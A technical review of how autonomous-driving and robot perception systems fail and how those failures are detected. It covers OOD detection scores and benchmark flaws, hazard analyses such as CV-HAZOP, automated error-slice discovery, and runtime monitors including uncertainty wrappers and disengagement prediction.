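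In *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu treat each input as a statistical test and adjust the decision rule as inputs arrive, so that the expected share of false alarms among all alarms stays below a chosen limit. This controls the right quantity but adds no information to the score. If the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly and unfamiliar inputs are rare, the only way to stay below the limit is to raise very few alarms.

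The example detector could still be useful offline, to help an engineer choose images for labelling. Unfamiliar frames are about 16 times as common among those it flags as in a random sample.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that these scores do not measure unfamiliarity. Training makes a classifier learn features that separate its classes from one another, but does not make it learn what separates those classes from everything else. MSP and the energy score reflect how unsure the network is about which known label to assign, while the distance scores reflect how unusual the network's features are. An unfamiliar object can therefore have ordinary features and receive a confident label.

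In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its training did not require it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance level. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

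Confidence-based scores can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. The scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of new classes, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

Li and colleagues reject several remedies. Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not help in principle, because a model trained on unlimited images of cats and trucks would have no epistemic uncertainty left but could still be shown a dog. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. When they trained this class on cups and skyscrapers, the network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

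They also reject generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. One of their examples uses a single number in place of an image. Familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar values around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar values far below 0 flags only high values and reaches 0.92, the best possible.

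Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that example also shows a difficulty with doing so. The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar values happen to lie on the high side. Any estimate of that probability needs an assumption about what other inputs might appear, and they note that in driving these are different each time.

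Li and colleagues estimated how well a classifier's features can, at best, be used to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both kinds of image together. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet images, the oracle's AUROC on a hard set of new classes was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

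The oracle may still make the features look more informative than they are. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained similar linear classifiers on features from 11 ImageNet networks and from 6 network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images. They tested each classifier both on new images from the unfamiliar dataset used to train it and on a dataset left out of its training.

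| Familiar data | AUROC, same unfamiliar dataset | AUROC, dataset left out | AUROC, score fitted without unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Most of the classifier's apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, it did worse on a left-out dataset than a simple distance-based score that had used no unfamiliar images. Researchers often tune one constant in a score on a separate validation dataset, and Lee and Kang found that this did not inflate the results.

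The argument is weaker against scores that use more than the last layer. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests whether OOD scores merely pick out images that are difficult for a network. It divides familiar images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then compares each group with unfamiliar images. The scores tested include GRAM, which compares correlations among features in many layers with those seen in training.

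| Score | AUROC, right vs wrong familiar images | AUROC, unfamiliar vs right | AUROC, unfamiliar vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

As Li and colleagues would predict, MSP has trouble separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network misclassifies. GRAM cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, but it separates unfamiliar images equally well from familiar images that the network classifies correctly and from those it misclassifies. The averages include easy cases such as handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about dogs and cats. But they do show that a network trained only to classify can retain some information about familiarity, even if its final confidence does not reflect it.

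### Whether usefulness is enough

Someone who relies on a perception system may care only whether its output is wrong, not whether the input is unfamiliar. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) takes this view and holds that a detector should reject any input the deployed model would misclassify. By this standard, the deer should be rejected because no available label is right. The snow-covered car, like an ordinary photograph, should be rejected only if the model gets it wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise recommends testing familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe the target as "silent failures", meaning wrong predictions made with high confidence.

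On this view, it is an advantage that MSP flags difficult familiar images. Of the three scores in the table above, it is the best at finding misclassified familiar images, and a planner should be careful with those too. But MSP still misses the dog that a network confidently labels a truck, which is an error by either standard.

An engineer may also need to know why the system rejected an input. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity, recommends judging whether an input is unfamiliar separately from whether the classifier is uncertain about it. In its tests, a generative model separated altered recordings from familiar ones extremely well, while MSP mainly reflected the classifier's uncertainty. This suggests that generative models can work better than Li and colleagues allow, at least outside photography.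 Some monitors predict errors directly, which avoids this disagreement.

### Faults in the tests

Many standard test sets contain the familiar classes they are supposed to exclude. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl and colleagues mention a "hayfield" class that overlaps with ImageNet's "hay", and photographs of the sky that include aeroplanes. These tests count it as an error when an OOD detector correctly accepts such an image. Other test sets inflate detectors' scores. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which many modern networks train before they learn the benchmark's 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for such networks, although their accuracy hardly changed.

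*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a cleaner test from labelling errors in ImageNet itself. It starts with 2,597 validation images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two people examined each image, using a language model's description and reverse image search, and a third joined when they disagreed. They found 655 images that clearly showed something outside the classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 did contain an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

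The unfamiliar images in this test come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so differences in how the photographs were gathered cannot help to separate them. The researchers tried 21 scores on eight classifiers, and the lowest FPR@95 for any classifier was 64.4%. For EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, the lowest was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked test set, and 1.2% on a set of plant photographs. Vision-language models reached 51.3% on this test when they were also given the names of likely lookalikes.

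Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since 655 images give a margin of less than 4 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from how the images were chosen. The people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled every one of them, and more than half show a close relative of the class in the original label. The result is a fair warning about lookalikes, but it is not an estimate of how often a car's vision system would mistake a deer for a pedestrian.

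*ICONIC-444* controls the contents of its test sets differently. Krumpl and colleagues photographed objects of one class at a time as they fell through a sorting machine, and cleaned the machine between runs. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, and each image shows a different object. They trained two network designs on four tasks, ranging from 7 classes of almond products to 324 classes of food, and tested 22 scores. The networks were 93% to 96% accurate and had a calibration error below 5%. The table gives the average FPR@95 for five of the scores.

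| Score | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 44% | 34% | 19% | 20% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 37% | 20% | 24% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 54% |
| MSP | 69% | 61% | 57% | 62% |

A system that relies on maximum softmax probability (MSP) can accept most unfamiliar images even when its network is accurate and well calibrated. GRAM did best, but its perfect result on unrelated photographs may be partly due to the plain blue background of every training image, which those photographs lack. On the almond task, with one of the two designs, GRAM still accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

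A careless choice of test class can also make a working method look broken. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark, which means that supposedly unfamiliar documents usually scored as more familiar than the rest. These documents were memos, but memos were also in the network's training data and in the data used to fit the score. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 0.911. The study retrained 35 models, 20 on documents and 15 on newsgroup posts.

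Balachandran also proposes a check that needs no retraining. It flags a class as leaked if a classifier with access to the labels can separate it almost perfectly, but the best score fitted without those labels has an AUROC below 0.65. In controlled tests on image classifiers, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean cases. Across 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. Leaks are therefore more likely in custom tests, for instance if an engineer declares cyclists "unfamiliar" without retraining a detector that was trained on them.

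Results also depend on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl and colleagues) tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training methods, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and score accounted for another 21%, more than either did alone. OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and AUROC fell slightly beyond that. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also make the network's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images more alike.

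Several scores performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and test them. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal features, had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but it came 14th of 22 on the food-sorting images when Krumpl and colleagues ranked the scores by false-positive rate at 99%. The score that ranks first in a published benchmark may therefore perform only moderately well on an engineer's own network.

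Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest choosing a score by the geometry of the network's features, for example how tightly each class clusters. They trained a model on measurements from one network design and used it to recommend a shortlist of scores for another, without testing the second design on unfamiliar images. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere. An engineer would still have to find out which score on the shortlist is best.

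## Finding and naming failure modes before deployment

A confidence score of 0.62 helps a planner decide how far to trust one bounding box. An engineer can do more with a description of when the detector fails. If she knows that it misses pedestrians standing in front of a low sun, she can guess why (the sun overexposes that part of the image) and choose a remedy, such as adding a radar or keeping the car off westbound roads at sunset. The description also covers the missed pedestrians, who have no score because the detector draws no box for them. Once engineers have named the failure mode, they can build a monitor that watches for its conditions, or give it a standard code that other modules can process.

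In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases, which are single examples, from failure modes, which are patterns that predict how a model will respond to new inputs. If a detector misses ten pedestrians at sunset, each miss is a failure case. To show that missing pedestrians at sunset is a failure mode, an engineer also has to count the pedestrians the detector found at sunset and compare the miss rate with the rate at other times.

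### Hazard analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component of a system can fail, the effects of each failure and a countermeasure. For example, dirt on a camera lens can hide part of the road, and a washer can remove it. Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and rank failures by the product of the ratings. This ranking can be misleading, because a deadly failure that is rare and easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, below a moderate one that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

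FMEA works best for parts whose ways of failing are already known, such as lenses and cables. A neural network can miss a pedestrian without any part breaking, so its failures are harder to list. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) instead uses hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry that needs little prior knowledge of the system. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a guide to the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Analysts list the parameters of each part of a system and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what it could mean, what would result and whether that would do harm.

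CV-HAZOP applies the method to the whole imaging chain, from the scene to the program's output. The chain has seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year.

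The guide word "in front of" leads to a test image for low sun. An annotated copy of the list, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, contains the first four steps:

1. The location is "light sources" and the parameter is their position.
2. "In front of" means that a light source is part of the scene, ahead of the camera.
3. As a consequence, the camera may see the source directly.
4. The hazards are overexposed areas, reflections from the lens, false rays and blooming, in which light spills into neighbouring pixels.
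5. The engineer photographs a street at sunset with the sun in the frame and a pedestrian crossing in front of it, so that the overexposed area cuts into her outline.

The engineer also needs a comparison image with the same pedestrian at the same distance but the sun outside the frame. If the detector finds the pedestrian only in the comparison image, glare is the likely cause of the miss, and she can repeat the test with other people, distances and sun heights. The opposite guide word, "behind", leads to a different test. When the light is behind the camera, shadows are short and contrast is low, and according to the list, transparent objects may go unnoticed. An image of a glass bus shelter would be a good test.

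Zendel and colleagues used the list to check three datasets for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries applied. They found 34 of these hazards in one set of indoor scenes, 57 in another and 76 (26%) in the driving dataset, KITTI. All three datasets lacked many effects of fog, of several light sources together and of the sensor itself.

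The experts also marked the hazards in the images, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on those images. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error as the whole images, so the size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) similarly found, with nine algorithms, that frames containing hazards tended to be the difficult ones. These results are good evidence that experts can identify difficult areas, but weaker evidence for the guide words, because an expert might have recognised the same areas without them.

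### A tree for glare

HAZOP files each hazard under the location where it first arises, but glare depends on several things at once. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, traces failures to the system itself ("self"), the environment and the target, the thing that the system is trying to perceive. A State Tree lists possible sources under these three headings, and a Factor Tree links the sources to factors such as glare and then to the task. Williams's example is the detection of a car. A small tree for the pedestrian might look like this:

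- Task: detect the pedestrian
  - Factor: glare, measured by the share of overexposed pixels around her
    - Self: the camera's direction and exposure time, dirt on the windscreen
    - Environment: the height and bearing of the sun, a wet road that reflects it
    - Target: her position relative to the sun

The remedy depends on the branch. Engineers can shorten the exposure, clean the windscreen or choose another route, but they cannot control where the pedestrian is. Williams would then fit a model that predicts from the states of these sources how likely the system is to detect the target. A company could use it to state, for example, that "detection probability drops to 90% in heavy rain", though this figure is his illustration and not a measurement. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether two engineers would draw similar trees, or whether drawing one reveals hazards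 that a plain list would miss.

### Sorting observed errors

Once a detector exists, engineers can run it on labelled images and classify its errors by how the predicted boxes match the real objects.

| Result of matching | Type of error | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| An object without a box | Missed detection | Did a candidate box score just below the threshold? |
| A box without an object | False alarm | Did the annotators overlook a real object? |
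| A match with different labels | Wrong class | Does the detector have a label for this object? |
| A match with little overlap | Badly placed box | Does something hide the object's edges? |

*fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) builds a similar scheme into a tool for designers. The designer draws boxes around the objects a future user would care about, and an algorithm pairs them with the model's boxes to minimize the total mismatch in label and position. An engineer who copies this approach should reject pairs that barely overlap. Otherwise the algorithm may pair a missed pedestrian with a false alarm across the street and record the two errors as one wrong label.

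The failure types depend on what the designer expected. Ten practitioners tried the tool on an imaginary app that teaches foreign words for objects in photographs. "Unnecessary" detections made up 56.4% of the results, misses 24.5% and wrong labels 8.2%. A parked car in the background is unnecessary in a vocabulary lesson, but a planner may need to account for it.

Moore and colleagues also drew up a taxonomy of 13 failure modes at three levels. A blurry input image is a sensing failure, mistaking a pedestrian for a car is an observation failure, and braking too late is a reaction failure. All three can lead to the same collision, but fixing them requires work on different parts of the car. They based the taxonomy largely on earlier classifications of human and machine error, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. The tool's automatic rules cover only the observation level.

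### Automatic search for weak groups

An error type such as "missed detection" does not specify the conditions in which the error occurs. To find these conditions, researchers have written programs that search for groups of images on which a model performs poorly, often called error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members have something recognisable in common. The search must use images outside the model's training set, because a network may make almost no errors on the images it trained on.

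Early methods grouped failures by their features, then relied on people or captioning software to describe each group. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that these groups often lacked a common theme. It instead first tags the images with attributes, using a model that handles both images and text, and then looks for combinations of tags with many errors. In *VISLIX* (2025), a person explores groups of detected objects on screen and searches for more in plain language.

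*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written hypotheses. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits the condition, from 0 to 1, and the program keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. The method confirmed that detectors mistake dumpsters for trucks, rejected "very distant cars" as a failure condition, and found too few examples to judge cars hidden by trees.

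To test the method, three experts defined 21 groups of errors made by four detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking which errors belonged to each group. A language model then checked whether each group a program reported matched one of the experts' groups.

| Method | Groups reported | Reported groups that matched | Experts' groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
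| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

Another common measure, Precision@10, takes the ten images that a program ranks as most typical of a group and calculates the fraction that belong to the best-matching known group (*CB-SLICE*, 2026). GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63.

Both methods would probably do worse on a detector in development. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the 21 groups. This makes scoring easier but removes the scattered errors that can lead a search to report a false pattern.

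When a program tests many groups and few are real weaknesses, chance patterns can outnumber real ones, just as false alarms do when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 40 of 1,000 groups are real weaknesses, a test that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 32 real groups and 48 false ones, so 60% of the findings are wrong. Madras and colleagues measured this share, the false discovery rate, at 40% to 95% for programs in which language models search for patterns in the behaviour of text and image generators. The figures may differ for perception systems, but the same arithmetic applies.

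Their remedy is to spend half the budget on finding candidate patterns and the other half on testing them with new outputs. Each test gives a *p*-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the pattern is not real. The program converts it to an e-value, *E* = κ*p*<sup>κ−1</sup>, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. To limit the false discovery rate to α among *K* candidates, it reports the largest number *k* for which the *k*-th highest e-value is at least

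*K* / (α*k*)

With 20 candidates, a limit of 10% and κ = 0.5, reporting ten patterns requires e-values of at least 20, or *p*-values of 0.0006 or less. The usual threshold of 0.05 is 80 times as high. The guarantee holds even when candidates overlap, as "night" and "dark clothing" do. Madras and colleagues used a slightly more powerful version of this rule, which brought the false discovery rate down to about 10%, but the programs also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Their new method, which adjusts to the number of patterns actually tested, recovered some of the lost discoveries.

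People can also misread a group of images found by a program. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants groups of images an object-detection model had trouble with, asked them to describe where it does badly, and checked the 180 descriptions against other images that fitted them. Participants were right more often when they saw groups from two search algorithms than when they saw random errors. But a description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently.

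A group of errors can share a clear theme without revealing a weakness, because the group may leave out similar images that the system handled correctly. Suppose a program shows 20 missed stop signs that all stand in snow. If the detector found another 380 signs in snow, its miss rate there is 5%, which may be no worse than elsewhere, so snow may not be the cause.

If a group is a real failure mode, knowing about it can help improve the model. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on all the bicycle images in COCO, and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 28.6%. When they gave extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people, it rose to 33.6%. A run with extra weight on randomly chosen bicycle images would show how much of the gain came from choosing the right group.

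### What practitioners do

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues report in *Faulty or Ready?* (2023) that few of these methods had reached practice. They interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for about an hour each. Four had built a vision model only a few times, and the rest had more experience. The researchers gave them all the same imaginary task of deciding whether a model that recognises rooms for blind people was ready for use. In the scenario, an intern had trained the model on photographs from the web. The researchers had planted several faults, such as training images that were bright and professional when users would take their own pictures at home.

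Most participants began with the errors they could already see, using a table of which rooms the model confused. Only two mentioned that users' photographs might be darker or otherwise different. About three quarters of the more experienced participants discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. Participants often guessed at a cause and went straight to retraining, and only three tested their guess first, for example by covering part of an image. The only research tools they used for finding failures were a few that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. They also disagreed about when the model would be good enough to release.

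Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that their single, simple scenario leaves out the pressures of real projects, and that practices may differ after deployment. They recruited partly through their own contacts, so the interviews show what kinds of oversight occur but not how common each is in the industry. The interviews also predate the search tools of 2025 and 2026, which some teams may since have adopted.

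### The objection that no list is complete

The most dangerous failure mode may be one that nobody has listed. Zendel and colleagues did not consider their list final, and it had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023). Zhang and colleagues accept that generated hypotheses may be incomplete and that a search can overlook conditions that are rare in the data. In their tests, the patterns from the language model's general knowledge and those from the images overlapped by only 14%, so relying on one source would have missed many of the patterns from the other.

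The usual defence of listing failure modes is that the list shows what the engineers considered, so others can notice what they left out. For example, in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) had a language model suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection, kept six that he could recognise automatically, and looked for them in 1,000 frames of driving footage. Only three frames had glare, and only two were dark. Under his protocol, a test report must state such gaps alongside the results, so a reader would learn that the detector was barely tested in glare.

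The same study shows how a list can be falsely reassuring. Hüger selected 200 frames by risk and reports that 98.5% contained a "critical failure", against 34% of 200 random frames. Much of the difference comes from the definition, because a frame counts only if it meets a listed condition, and 634 of the 1,000 frames met none. The detector missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the frames selected by risk (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). The selection also left out all three frames with glare.

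A likely reason for the lower miss rate is that Hüger used the detector's own boxes to recognise small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. A frame in which the detector missed everyone could not receive any of those tags. Engineers can avoid this by identifying conditions from information that doesn't depend on the detector. For example, they can calculate whether the camera faces a low sun using only the time and the car's position and heading.

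## Detecting failures while the system runs

While the car drives, a small program can repeat the same calculation of the sun's position and warn the planner whenever the camera faces a low sun. Such a program is a monitor, a component that estimates during operation whether the perception output can be trusted.

Engineers can write a rule like this only for failure modes they have found. Most monitors instead learn from a record of the system's past errors. The record can include errors the detector made with a score of 0.99 and objects it missed, if someone or something else noticed them.

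### Predicting failure from the image

Vision systems failed abruptly and without warning, so *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed ALERT, an early method for predicting those failures. ALERT learns from images for which a vision system's accuracy is known, then predicts from a new image alone how well that system will do. It worked for tasks as different as labelling pixels, estimating camera parameters and predicting how memorable a picture is.

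A second program can predict an error that the first could not avoid, because recognising a hard image is often easier than interpreting it. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of low resolution. Knowing that an image is coarse doesn't help a network name the object in it, so training tends to discard this information, even though it is useful for estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong.

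In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues built a monitor for a drone that flew through a forest with a single forward camera. The drone's software estimated depth from the video and chose among 78 candidate paths. To get training labels, the researchers also recorded the scene with a stereo camera and treated its depth as the truth. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly sorted into safe and colliding. After training on 50,000 images, the monitor used the current image and the motion between recent frames to produce a failure score from 0 to 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and moved without rotating for three seconds to get a steadier view in different light.

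Discarding the images with the highest failure scores reduced the remaining depth error more than choosing them by the depth software's own variance. On flights at 1.5 metres a second, the drone with the monitor flew over 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in, further than without it. The monitor flagged overexposed images, fast rotations and open ground unlike the forest. The researchers had no stereo record of these flights, so they could not count how many alarms were justified.

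One score for a whole image doesn't show where the problem is, so Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a monitor on small patches of the image. Their wheeled robot used two cameras to decide whether points on the floor ahead were free of obstacles, and during training a Kinect depth sensor checked the same points. Each patch got one of four labels: obstacle correctly found, obstacle missed, free floor correctly recognised, or false alarm. The trained monitor needs only the image from one camera and outputs a map of the probability of each outcome. A planner can use the map to locate obstacles that the detector is likely to have missed, which it can't do from the detector's output alone.

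The researchers collected six million patches over 1.4 kilometres of driving. The monitor predicted the right outcome about 90% of the time, averaged over the four outcomes. This rose to 96% when they left out the 30% of cases with the highest uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout. Most of the predicted failures involved reflections or the dark edges at the bottom of walls.

A monitor can also identify the cause of a failure, so that the robot can choose a remedy. For example, refocusing the camera will not help in an unlit room. In *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View*, Hatfalvi (2022) built a monitor that distinguishes motion blur, poor focus, overexposure and underexposure. It also predicts failures caused by the direction of the light or the camera's angle.

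### The uncertainty wrapper

A failure score of 0.3 from a monitor is no more a trustworthy probability than a detector's 0.62. Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, designed a monitor that gives an error probability with a statistical bound. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced this "uncertainty wrapper", which treats the model inside it as a black box and covers three sources of error:

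- Model fit: the errors that the model makes even on good images of the kind it was built for.
- Input quality: the additional errors due to rain, darkness, a dirty lens and so on.
- Scope compliance: the risk that someone is using the model where it was never meant to work, such as a recogniser of German traffic signs on American roads.

Scope can also change without anyone crossing a border. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

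For the first two sources, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions such as whether it is raining hard or whether the lens is steamed up. Each route through the tree ends in a "leaf", a group of images taken in similar conditions. The engineer counts the model's errors on the calibration images in each leaf and calculates an upper bound on the error rate. If a leaf has *n* independent images and no errors, the bound *u* at 99.9% confidence satisfies

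(1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.001

The resulting bound is 3.4% for 200 images and 0.7% for 1,000. In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf of the tree that fits the current conditions and reports that leaf's bound. An expert can read the tree and check whether its splits make sense.

A separate model estimates the probability that the car is within the intended scope, for instance from its GPS position. Suppose the leaf's bound on the error probability is 2% and there is a 5% chance that the car is outside the scope. If the engineer cautiously counts every answer outside the scope as wrong, the overall bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%.

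In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the wrapper to sequences of images. They used 1,307 series of photographs taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They added artificial rain, haze, dirt and six other defects to the photographs, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. In sequences of ten images, the recogniser was wrong on 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far was wrong 5.57% of the time on average, and 3.69% of the time by the tenth image.

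The uncertainties of the single images can't simply be multiplied, because multiplication assumes that the errors are unrelated, and dirt on a lens spoils every image in the sequence. Multiplying ten uncertainties of 7.89% would give an error probability of about one in 100 billion, far too low compared with 3.69%. The extended wrapper instead adds features of the sequence to the decision tree's inputs. The two most useful were the share of answers that agree with the current majority and the total certainty of those answers. They improved the Brier score of the majority vote's uncertainty estimates from 0.0498 to 0.0356. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error probability, with 99.9% confidence. The original wrapper, which works on single images, had a lowest bound more than twice as high and reached it in only about half as many cases.

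The real confidence is probably below 99.9%. The calibration set contained 28 altered versions of each of 392 series, which means many images showed the same sign, but a standard bound would treat them as independent. The researchers also left out the scope model and tested only images within the intended scope. Their results therefore support the tree but don't measure how well a wrapper would detect that a car is on the wrong continent.

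### Tracing a fault to its source

Engineers can also compare modules with each other. Suppose the camera and the radar both place a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, but the lidar places her at 25. The lidar is probably wrong, because it disagrees with both of the others. With only a camera and a lidar, engineers could detect the error but not tell which sensor had made it. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, describe earlier work that arranges such tests in a "diagnostic graph", which links errors to individual modules. They object that these checks need redundant sensors, which can be expensive.

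One fault-detection method needs only a single camera. It measures properties such as the number of visible landmarks, image sharpness and apparent motion at several stages of the perception pipeline. It compares these measurements with predictions of what each possible fault would have produced, given how the vehicle was moving. The predictions come from 30 simulated scenarios per fault.

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability for each fault. For example, suppose three faults start out equally likely: a fast-moving scene, a damaged sensor and too little visible detail. If the measurements have likelihoods of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under these faults, the probabilities become 40%, 10% and 50%, so the cause is still unclear. The vehicle can then turn slightly and measure again. If the new likelihoods are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the probability of too little detail rises to 86%. The method's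 active version chooses the movement for which the faults' predicted measurements differ most, with a penalty for leaving the planned course.

Han and colleagues tested it in a simulated flight around the asteroid Apophis, with one test case for each of the three faults. Every method, including simple thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active version identified mild ones. The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is on the list. It identifies a physical cause, such as a broken lens, but the engineer still has to work out which modules that affects. A car in traffic would have less freedom than a spacecraft to turn its camera to diagnose a fault.

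### Disengagements seven seconds ahead

A monitor can also predict failures of the whole car rather than of individual modules. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, used data from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. The drives included 2,549 disengagements, in which the car handed back control or the safety driver took over. He trained networks to distinguish the ten seconds before a disengagement from ten seconds of ordinary driving.

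A network that received only speed, steering and acceleration predicted failures with 78.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 79.6% for a network that received the car's planned paths and 85.1% for one that received camera images. Averaging the three networks' failure probabilities raised accuracy to 89.1%. The combination predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead and raised a false alarm in under 15% of the ordinary sequences. Kuhn expects some failures to stay unpredictable, such as those that begin when a pedestrian suddenly appears.

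The test was easier than real driving in two ways. Half of its sequences ended in a disengagement, but disengagements are rare on the road, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones, as they do with unfamiliar inputs. The other sequences were chosen at random, and the car drove noticeably faster in them. The network that used speed and steering did worst on slow drives without a disengagement and fast drives that ended in one, so it had partly learned to treat slow driving as a sign of disengagement. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising complicated places such as junctions. Comparing disengagements with successful drives through the same junctions would show how much.

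### What a monitor should read

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found this kind of shortcut in another system, VAD, a network that turns camera images into a driving plan. One task for the trained monitors was to predict when VAD's planned direction would differ from a human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The navigation command alone (such as "turn left") predicted this with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. The best monitor reached 0.925, but every monitor was close to chance on sharply curved paths.

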